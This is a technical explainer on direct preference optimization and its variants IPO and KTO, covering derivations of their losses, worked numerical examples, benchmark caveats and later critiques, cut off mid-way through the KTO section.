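# The Rapid Proliferation of DPO Variants: IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and What They Show About the Barrier to Entry

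## How does direct preference optimization work?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure used to train ChatGPT. RLHF needs a second model to score responses and a reinforcement-learning loop to train the first model against those scores. DPO replaces both with a single loss function, which ordinary training code can compute on a fixed dataset of comparisons.

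Other researchers soon began to alter DPO's loss function. IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO appeared within twelve months, and dozens more variants within about eighteen. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says DPO's most important effect was to lower the barrier to entry for experimenters. The many variants look like evidence for his view, but the strength of that evidence depends on what each one changes in the original loss and whether the change helps.

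### Preference pairs and the two-stage method

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, so its logarithm is the sum of their log probabilities. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

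Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the policy learns to imitate example responses by raising the log-probability of each token in them. The quality of the examples limits the result, because the policy sees only what to copy. A preference pair adds a counterexample. It consists of a prompt, a chosen response y_w (w for "winning") and a rejected response y_l (l for "losing"). In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) measured how much the rejected responses help when training a model to summarize Reddit posts. Further SFT on the chosen summaries alone raised the model's win rate against the reference summaries from 45% to 52%, while training with a loss on the full pairs raised it to 83%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the judge was an AI ranking model that also helped pick the best checkpoint, and the summaries grew from 24 to 41 words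 on average, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

Most of the variants take their preference pairs from the same public dataset, UltraFeedback. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it by gathering 63,967 prompts, drawing four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and having GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A higher-scoring response can then serve as the chosen one and a lower-scoring response as the rejected one. Much of this literature therefore relies on GPT-4's preferences, even where it refers to "human preferences".

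RLHF uses such pairs in two stages. The first fits a reward model r(x, y), a network that outputs a number for the quality of a response. Pairs contain no numbers, only choices, so the fit needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of one response beating another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

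Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged, and DPO relies on this property. Fitting the reward model means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each recorded preference, averaged over the dataset.

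In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, normally the SFT model. The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Penalising this divergence, known as KL regularisation, is necessary because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift towards strange, badly written text that the reward model scores highly, or to produce only a few high-scoring answers.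 β sets the strength of the penalty.

The second stage is the more resource-intensive one. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2023) points out that its standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates the expected reward. PPO also generates new responses throughout training, which slows every step, and Zhao and colleagues say that tuning it takes "niche expertise".

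### The derivation

DPO reaches the same objective by algebra. The argument has three steps, and Lambert writes out every line in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course.

**The optimal policy for a given reward.** Take any reward function and look for the policy that maximises the second-stage objective. Dividing the objective by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

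If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would be a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions coincide. The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that, and Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

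The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, A and B, with reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards 0 and 1. The optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.40 when β = 1, 0.65 when β = 0.5, and practically 1 when β = 0.1. Earlier work already contained this formula, as the DPO paper acknowledges, but it was of little direct use because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write.

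**The reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward is β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the example with β = 1, the log-ratios are 0.705 for B and −0.295 for A, and log Z(x) is 0.295. Adding log Z(x) to each log-ratio gives 1 and 0, the rewards at the start of the example. The relation also holds in reverse. *PILAF* (2025), a later paper on collecting preference data, states that any policy is optimal for a reward equal to β times its own log-ratio. A policy therefore defines a reward function even in the middle of training, which is why the DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

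**The cancellation.** The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. In the example, 0.705 minus −0.295 is 1, the correct difference, with no need to know Z(x). What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Putting the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the optimal one and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

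$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

This loss is the reward-model loss from the first stage of RLHF, except that β times the log-ratio replaces the reward model. The expression inside σ is the margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one.

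DPO was one of several objectives published in spring 2023 that don't need a reward model. RRHF, which can use human rankings directly, came out in April, and the direct version of SLiC-HF came out shortly before DPO in May. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) also did without a reward model, in robotics.

### The loss during training

Lambert's version of the loss takes four lines of code. For each pair of responses, the program sums the token log-probabilities of each response under both the policy and the reference model, then combines the four sums. Because the reference model never changes, the program can compute its two sums in advance and then remove the model from memory. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

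At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio and every margin is zero, and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693 for any dataset and any β. If β is 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, and training raises the log-probability of a chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the margin becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss for that pair falls to 0.313. If the two log-probabilities moved the opposite way, the loss would be 1.313.

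Each gradient update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to β times the probability of the wrong order under the current scores. That probability starts at 0.5 for every pair. In the example, it falls to 0.27 for the pair with a margin of 1 and rises to 0.73 for the pair with a margin of −1, so badly ordered pairs have more influence on training. The weight shrinks as a margin grows but never reaches zero, and the overfitting argument behind IPO starts from this fact.

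β does here what it did in RLHF, by a different mechanism. With β = 1, a gap of 3 between the two log-ratios already makes a margin of 3, and the updates for that pair fade away. With β = 0.1 the gap has to reach 30 first, so the policy travels further from the reference model. No term in the code measures the KL divergence as training goes along. The dataset and β together fix where training is heading, whereas PPO checks the policy's distance on freshly generated text.

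The form of the loss limits DPO in two ways. One is that the loss depends only on the margin, so it is the same whether the chosen response gained 5 and the rejected one lost 5, or the chosen response *lost* 5 and the rejected one lost 15. The second case is common in practice. Lambert describes a run on a small model from Olmo, an open research family, in which the margin widened while the probability of the chosen responses could still drift down. The other limit is that DPO is offline, which means it trains the policy on a fixed dataset, often written by other models, and not on the policy's own new responses. DPO and RLHF are equivalent at the ideal optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data include every response that matters. Real datasets include only a small fraction of those responses, and the proof guarantees nothing about the rest. The code is simple, but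 users needed until the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that made it work well.

### How researchers score the result

The papers on DPO variants measure answer quality mostly with three benchmarks, all of which use an AI judge, because a lower loss does not prove that a model writes better answers.

AlpacaEval 2 has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, and reports how often the model wins. Such judges favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate rose from 23% to 64% when it was asked for detailed rather than concise answers. The paper's length-controlled win rate corrects for this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length, and then setting the length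 term to zero. This narrowed the range to 42–52% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Arena-Hard works in a similar way. Its opponent is an older GPT-4, and its 500 difficult, mostly technical prompts were filtered from Chatbot Arena by Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to 80 questions in eight categories on a scale from 1 to 10.

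The three benchmarks differ a good deal in how well they separate models. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models and found that the confidence intervals did not overlap for 87% of pairs on Arena-Hard, 83% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 23% on MT-Bench. They built Arena-Hard themselves, but the gap to MT-Bench is too wide to be explained by that, and a difference of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench means very little. On all three, when GPT-4 has labelled the training pairs and a GPT-4 model grades the answers, a high score partly measures agreement with GPT-4. The benchmarks have stayed in use despite this, and *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) used all three to compare a new variant with DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO.

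### Five parts to change

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists nine preference losses. Nearly all of them score two responses, subtract one score from the other, and pass the difference through some function. A researcher who wants a new objective can keep most of DPO and replace one or more of five parts.

| Part | In DPO | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a response | β times the log-ratio, summed over all tokens | Average log-probability per token (length normalisation) |
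| Shape of the loss | −log σ of the margin, which keeps falling as the margin grows | A squared error, or a hinge that is flat beyond a threshold |
| Target margin | None | A set amount by which the chosen response has to lead |
| Tie to the reference model | Built into the score | No tie, or an added SFT term |
| Form of the data | Pairs | Single responses with a good or bad label, or ranked lists |

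*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts the field under four headings, one of which covers methods that generate new responses during training and so are no longer offline. The five parts are also not independent. Removing the reference model changes the score too, and a squared error needs a target margin because without one the loss would be smallest when the policy had learned nothing.

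## What do ΨPO and IPO change?

DPO is equivalent to RLHF at the optimum of the loss, so it matters where that optimum lies on real data. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind showed that it can lie very far from the reference model, however strong the KL regularisation is. Their paper, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, was released in October 2023, five months after DPO. It introduced a general objective, ΨPO, which has RLHF and DPO as a special case, and a new method, identity preference optimization (IPO), which is another special case. IPO replaces DPO's loss curve, which keeps falling, with a parabola that has a lowest point, and adds a target margin. It keeps the reference model, the preference pairs and the offline training.

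### An objective without rewards

RLHF converts comparisons into rewards and then maximises the rewards. ΨPO works directly on the preference probability p\*(y ≻ y′ | x), the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. The policy writes y. Its opponent y′ comes from a second distribution, μ, which stands for whatever model or mixture of models wrote the responses in the dataset. The objective is

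$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, so a response never scores lower for winning more often. τ sets the strength of the KL regularisation, as β does in DPO.

Setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)), the log-odds of winning, recovers RLHF. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preference probability is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). The log-odds function is the inverse of σ, so applying Ψ gives the reward difference r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over the opponents y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant that does not affect which policy is best, so the objective is equivalent to that of RLHF, with τ in place of β. DPO has the same optimum, so it corresponds to the same Ψ.

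Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. Their criticism of DPO applies to data where those rewards are infinite.

### Why DPO can overfit

Log-odds change slowly when the win probability is near 0.5 and very quickly when it is near 1. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. An objective built on log-odds therefore rewards a policy heavily for making near-certain wins slightly more certain.

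At certainty the log-odds are infinite. Suppose that people prefer y to y′ every time. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a probability of 1 only if the reward gap between the two is infinite. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor of e^(r/τ), so the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\; e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))/\tau}$$

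An infinite gap makes this ratio zero whether τ is 0.01 or 1,000, so the term that should keep the policy near the reference model has no effect.

Few preferences are unanimous, but small samples make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer y, three independent annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. A single annotator always makes the preference look unanimous, in one direction or the other, so every pair looks unanimous in a dataset with one verdict per pair. The DPO loss on such a pair has no minimum at any finite margin, and the weight on each update shrinks without reaching zero, so training keeps widening the margin for as long as it runs.

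RLHF fits its reward model to the same data, so its ideal rewards are infinite too. It is safer in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the data and the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards stays finite. If that gap is 3 and the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, the second stage gives the preferred one a probability of 0.95 at τ = 1 and 0.57 at τ = 10, so τ works as intended. On this account, DPO lost this accidental safeguard by dropping the separate reward model, the same change that made it attractive.

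The argument describes the result of training to convergence, but language model training stops earlier. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. But that distance then depends on the number of training steps, when β was supposed to control it.

### From the objective to a squared loss

A bounded Ψ avoids infinite rewards. The simplest choice is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO its name. The objective becomes the policy's average win rate against μ, minus τ times the KL divergence. Each response's reward is replaced by its win rate g(y), the average probability that it beats another response drawn from μ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so those of two responses can't differ by more than 1, and the ratio of the responses' probabilities can't change by more than a factor of e^(1/τ) from its value under the reference model.

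Reinforcement learning could maximise this objective with g(y) as the reward, but that would bring back the costs that DPO removed. The derivation of an offline loss starts from the optimal policy, which has the same form as in RLHF: π\*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(g(y)/τ). As in DPO, comparing two responses cancels the unknown constant. If h(y, y′) is the log-ratio of y minus the log-ratio of y′, the optimal policy satisfies

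$$h(y,y') = \frac{g(y)-g(y')}{\tau}$$

for every pair of responses. DPO, at the equivalent point, inserts the difference into the Bradley–Terry model. IPO treats these as equations to solve, by minimising the average squared difference between the two sides. The optimal policy brings that average to zero. It is also the only policy that does so, as long as μ and the reference model give positive probability to the same responses.

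The win rates on the right are unknown because a dataset contains only verdicts, I = 1 if y won and I = 0 if it lost, so the next step replaces g(y) − g(y′) with I. This works over the whole dataset, even though the two can differ on average for a given pair. Two equally good responses, for example, have a win-rate difference of 0, but their verdicts average ½. The replacement works because h is a term for y minus a term for y′, and the two responses are independent draws from μ. Averaged over all of y's opponents, the verdicts multiplying the term for y equal exactly g(y), and the term for y′ behaves in the same way. The two squared errors then differ only by a constant. Datasets that pair the best of several responses with a worse one don't draw the two independently, so for them the step is an approximation.

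Finally, each recorded pair counts twice, once as a win for y_w with target 1/τ and once as a loss for y_l with target 0. The average of (h − 1/τ)² and h² equals (h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant, which gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

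At τ = 0.1 the target gap between the two log-ratios is 5. The loss starts at 25, because both log-ratios are zero, and falls to zero when the gap reaches 5, for example when training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2.5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 2.5. If each has moved by 5, the gap is 10 and the next update narrows it, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

The name ΨPO can mean something different in later papers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) defines it as the average of Ψ(margin) for a convex function Ψ, and credits the definition to Azar and colleagues. Ψ is then the loss itself, −log σ(z) for DPO and (z − 1)² for IPO. In the original, Ψ acts on a probability q between 0 and 1, and IPO's Ψ is the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The difference matters because the derivation above reaches an offline loss only for the identity. The original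 results about ΨPO don't apply to a method merely because its loss is a function of the margin. The 2026 version of the IPO loss also has a different target. When β multiplies the log-ratios, the equivalent of the original target, 1/(2τ), is ½, so a target of 1 corresponds to twice the gap.

### Experiments with two and three responses

The simplest example has two responses, y₁ and y₂, and the reference model and μ both give them equal probability. y₁ always beats y₂. Half of y₁'s opponents are copies of itself, against which it wins half the time, so its win rate is ¾ and that of y₂ is ¼. The difference is ½, so IPO's optimal policy gives y₁ a probability of σ(0.5/τ).

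| τ | Probability of y₁ under DPO | Probability of y₁ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The two methods also differ when all values are finite. If y₁ wins 80% of the time, DPO at τ = 1 gives it a probability of 0.80 and IPO gives it 0.57. The same τ is a stronger restraint in IPO, so comparing the methods at the same τ tests them at different strengths of restraint.

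Azar and colleagues then trained small policies on sampled preferences. Each policy applied a softmax to three numbers to get the probabilities of three actions, a, b and c. They trained the policies for 18,000 steps with each loss at several values of τ, using ten random seeds for each setting. The first dataset had three preferences: a over b, b over c and a over c. DPO put all the probability on a at every τ. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when τ was large. Solving the IPO loss for this dataset gives probabilities for a of 0.34 at τ = 10, 0.45 at τ = 1 and 0.96 at τ = 0.1.

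A second experiment tested an action, c, that never wins. This case is more common than that of an action that never loses, because with many possible responses and little data, most responses will never win. In the paper's reported results, DPO sends c's probability to zero at every τ and IPO does not. But the dataset printed in the paper can't produce that result. It contains only one win for a over b and one for b over a, so c appears in neither method's loss, and lowering its probability would not reduce either loss. This is probably a misprint, since the DPO result is easy to verify. If c appears only as a loser, the DPO loss keeps falling as c's probability approaches zero.

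The largest experiment used 1,000 actions among which people are completely indifferent, and 1,000 sampled comparisons. Each action appears about twice, so by chance some record only wins and many record only losses. DPO gave a few lucky actions nearly all the probability and pushed unlucky ones down to about e^(−57). At low τ IPO also failed to recover the true preferences, but at higher τ it stayed close to uniform. With 100 actions and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the right answer as the data grew, and IPO needed a fraction of the data. This setting favours IPO, because the reference policy is already optimal and any method that stays near it will score well. The experiment therefore shows that τ works in IPO, but not whether IPO learns real preferences better than DPO.

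Azar and colleagues did not train a language model, leaving that to future work. They ran all their experiments on a cloud machine with four processor cores.

### The four-action example

Another experiment in the paper seems to show that DPO and IPO can disagree about which response is best. It uses a uniform reference policy and four actions with the following win probabilities.

| | against y₁ | against y₂ | against y₃ | against y₄ | Mean |
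|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

y₄ beats every other action. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks y₄ while DPO picks y₁, because the win probability of 0.99 against y₂ inflates y₁'s score.

That doesn't follow from the table if every pair is equally common in the data. A Bradley–Terry fit chooses the rewards so that each action's predicted wins match its recorded wins:

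$$\sum_j \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_j p^*(y_i \succ y_j)$$

The left side is the same increasing function of r_i for every action, so y₄, which has the highest mean win rate, gets the highest reward. With a uniform reference policy, DPO ranks actions by these rewards and IPO ranks them by mean win rate, so both give the same order. This holds for any μ, with the means weighted by μ, as long as both responses in a pair are drawn independently from it. Averaging the log-odds directly, without fitting rewards, also puts y₄ ahead, by 0.82 to 0.60.

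The methods do differ in how much probability they give to y₄:

| τ | Probability of y₄ under DPO | Probability of y₄ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

This calculation also conflicts with the claim that, in this example, DPO fails to approach the reference policy as τ grows. None of the win probabilities is 0 or 1, so the fitted rewards are finite and raising τ moves DPO toward the reference policy too. A small or unbalanced sample could have produced both of the reported results, but the paper does not describe how the pairs in this example were sampled, and no code was released. The example is weak evidence that the two methods prefer different responses. IPO's advantage in the paper depends on the one-sided data in the earlier experiments.

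### IPO in Hugging Face's library

Users of the method ran the first tests on language models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, maintains TRL, an open-source library that many people use for preference training. The release notes *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer* list IPO as a new option in TRL's existing DPO code. In early 2024 the company trained OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on the same dataset of AI feedback separately with DPO, IPO and KTO (a variant that needs only single responses marked good or bad). It published the models as a collection, *comparing dpo with ipo and kto*.

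TRL's IPO code initially computed the loss incorrectly. The notes for a later release, *DPO important fixes*, report a correction that led to consistent results in the newest experiments. The corrected code scores a response by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens, whereas DPO sums them. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation attributes the averaging to the IPO paper.

The paper contains no such average. Its formulas use the probability of a whole response, and its experiments used single actions, for which a sum and an average are equal. For language models, they differ greatly. If two responses have 200 tokens each and τ = 0.1, summing gives a target gap of 5 over the whole response, or 0.025 per token, which leaves the policy almost unchanged. Averaging gives a target gap of 5 per token, or 1,000 over the whole response. For responses of equal length n, averaging is the same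 as dividing τ by n, so here τ = 0.1 acts like 0.0005.

This probably explains why the summed version did badly at settings that suit DPO. It also weakens the link between IPO's theory and its use. A gap of 5 per token means that the probability ratio between the two responses changes by a factor of about 150 per token, on average. Few runs are likely to get that far, and until they do, the parabola only pushes the gap wider, as DPO's loss does. When the responses differ in length, averaging also normalises for length. This changes the score as well as the shape of the loss, so the derivation from win rates no longer applies exactly. Results reported as IPO can therefore come from two different objectives, depending on when researchers ran them and with what code. In August 2026 Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* still offered IPO as one of fifteen loss types.

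### What later analysis found

The squared loss constrains only the gap between two log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this does not keep the probability of either response near its reference value. IPO shares this weakness with DPO. If the target gap is 5, IPO's loss is zero for a pair whose chosen response has a log-ratio of −20 and whose rejected response has a log-ratio of −25.

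The lost probability can go to responses that the dataset doesn't contain. The appendix to the original paper gives an example with three responses, of which the data cover only two. At τ = 1, with y₁ always beating y₂, the loss is lowest when y₁ is 1.65 times as probable as y₂. Probabilities of 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10 satisfy this, and so do 0.062, 0.038 and 0.90. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that, because of this gap in coverage, some policies with the lowest possible IPO loss have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference model. IPO's guarantee of a unique optimum assumes that the data cover every response the reference model could write, which no language dataset comes close to doing.

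Another objection is that IPO can reach its target and still leave a pair in the wrong order, because the target is a fixed improvement on the reference model. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 higher than the chosen one and the target is 5, the rejected response is still 3 higher at zero loss. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general case. The finding is less damaging than it sounds, because summed log-probabilities depend heavily on length and a short bad answer can easily be more probable than a long good one. But it does show that the fixed target that prevents overfitting also limits how much IPO can correct.

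IPO's bounded objective also did not end the problem on language models. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) found that offline methods, with no exception for IPO, remain prone to overoptimisation, in which the policy moves too far from the reference model and its responses get worse. As a remedy, they built versions of DPO, IPO and KTO that update the reference model during training.

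*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent analysis, examines μ, the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison. It starts from IPO's practice of ranking responses by their average win rate against μ, which means that changing μ can change the ranking. Suppose that A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time, so a majority prefers A to either alternative. If the three are equally common in the data, IPO still makes B the most probable response, because B's frequent wins over C raise its average win rate to 0.62, compared with 0.57 for A. If A makes up 60% of the responses and the others 20% each, A moves ahead by 0.54 to 0.53.

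Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed μ puts the overall winner first for every possible set of preferences, but that for any given set with such a winner, some μ does. They also show that μ can't change the order if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition. IPO's derivation doesn't assume Bradley–Terry, but without some such structure in the preferences, its ranking depends on who wrote the responses in the dataset. DPO has the same problem, since with a uniform reference policy it ranks by the same win rates.

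μ matters more when developers repeat the process, using each new policy to write the responses for the next round. Chen and colleagues model this with one parameter for the share of responses that come from the current policy and another for how closely the reference model follows it. If preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy can chase the current favourite without ever settling. With 75% wins around the circle, a fixed reference model and all responses from the current policy, their condition for instability holds whenever τ is below about 0.14. If preferences have a strict and consistent order and the reference model is replaced by the current policy each round, all the probability eventually goes to a single response. An analysis in the same paper finds similar behaviour in DPO. Online training does not have to end this way: according to *Preference Tuning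 with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), one online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method that looks for a policy no other policy can beat on average.

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues built tables of preferences among four responses from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of rated answers, and applied the update formula to each table for 3,000 rounds. Oscillation in the 118 circular tables and concentration in the 4,924 consistently ordered ones both increased as the reference model followed the policy more closely. These simulations used small tables, and some of the circularity came from comparing each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as one of the dataset's rating scales. The results still suggest caution about the moving reference model that Gorbatovski's group tested on language models as a remedy, because an update that helps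 within one training run can remove the only fixed reference point if developers repeat it over many runs.

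## How does KTO learn without pairs?

IPO, like DPO, needs preference pairs, which few organisations outside research have. A company with a chatbot usually has one response per prompt and some sign of whether it worked. In February 2024, four months after IPO, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues at Stanford University and the start-up Contextual AI published *KTO*, which introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) for this kind of data. Each training example is a prompt, one response and a label, either desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh's *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO* gives the example of customer interactions, which a company can label by whether they led to a sale.

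In DPO, the rejected response serves as the baseline for the chosen one. KTO learns from single responses, which have a log-ratio but no such baseline, so it computes one from the policy and the reference model. It then passes the difference between the log-ratio and the baseline through a curve that levels off in both directions. The baseline and the curve both come from prospect theory, which describes how people make decisions under risk.

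### Prospect theory and human-aware losses

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory from experiments with gambles. Its value function gives the subjective worth of an outcome z, measured as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as the money a person already has:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} z^{\alpha} & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

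The median estimates in their 1992 paper were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these values, gaining $100 adds about 58 units of value and gaining $200 adds about 106, less than twice as much, because of diminishing sensitivity. Losing $100 subtracts 129 units, more than twice what gaining $100 adds, because of loss aversion.

Ethayarajh's group noticed that DPO has a similar structure, and defined a class of "human-aware losses" that includes it. A loss in this class multiplies a response's log-ratio by a positive factor, subtracts a reference point, and applies a value function that never decreases. The reference point is the average of the same scaled log-ratio over some distribution of responses. The result, multiplied by a coefficient that depends only on the data, is the loss for that example, up to a constant. DPO fits if the reference point is the rejected response's scaled log-ratio and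 the value function is log σ. PPO's clipped objective fits too, although proving this requires constructing a special distribution of responses that makes the reference point zero. Ordinary SFT does not fit, because it has no reference model from which to measure gains.

The definition is loose enough that meeting it explains little about why a loss works. An experiment with an offline version of PPO was more informative. The group ran PPO's objective on a fixed dataset and, instead of training a reward model, gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. After some changes to stabilise training, this matched DPO at every model size except 30 billion parameters. A reward of ±1 contains no more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the result suggested that simple labels could replace most of what a reward model provides. But the labels still came from pairs,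 so the experiment did not yet show that a method could learn without pairs.

### The loss term by term

KTO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

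Here r(x, y) is the log-ratio of the response and z₀ is the reference point. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and λ_y is whichever applies. Subtracting v from λ_y only keeps the loss from going below zero. β controls how quickly the curve levels off.

At the first step, every log-ratio is zero and so is z₀, so each example has a loss of 0.5 when both weights are 1. Suppose z₀ is later 3 and β = 0.1. A desirable response with a log-ratio of 13 is 10 above the reference point, so its value is σ(1) = 0.73 and its loss is 0.27. An undesirable response with a log-ratio of −7 is 10 below the reference point and also has a loss of 0.27. With a log-ratio of 13, the undesirable response would have a loss of 0.73.

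**The reference point.** In the definition, z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Estimating this average log-ratio from the policy's own responses would mean generating new text at every step, which is slow. The program instead takes a small batch of examples and gives each prompt the response that belongs to the next one, so that a question about tax might get a recipe for soup. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

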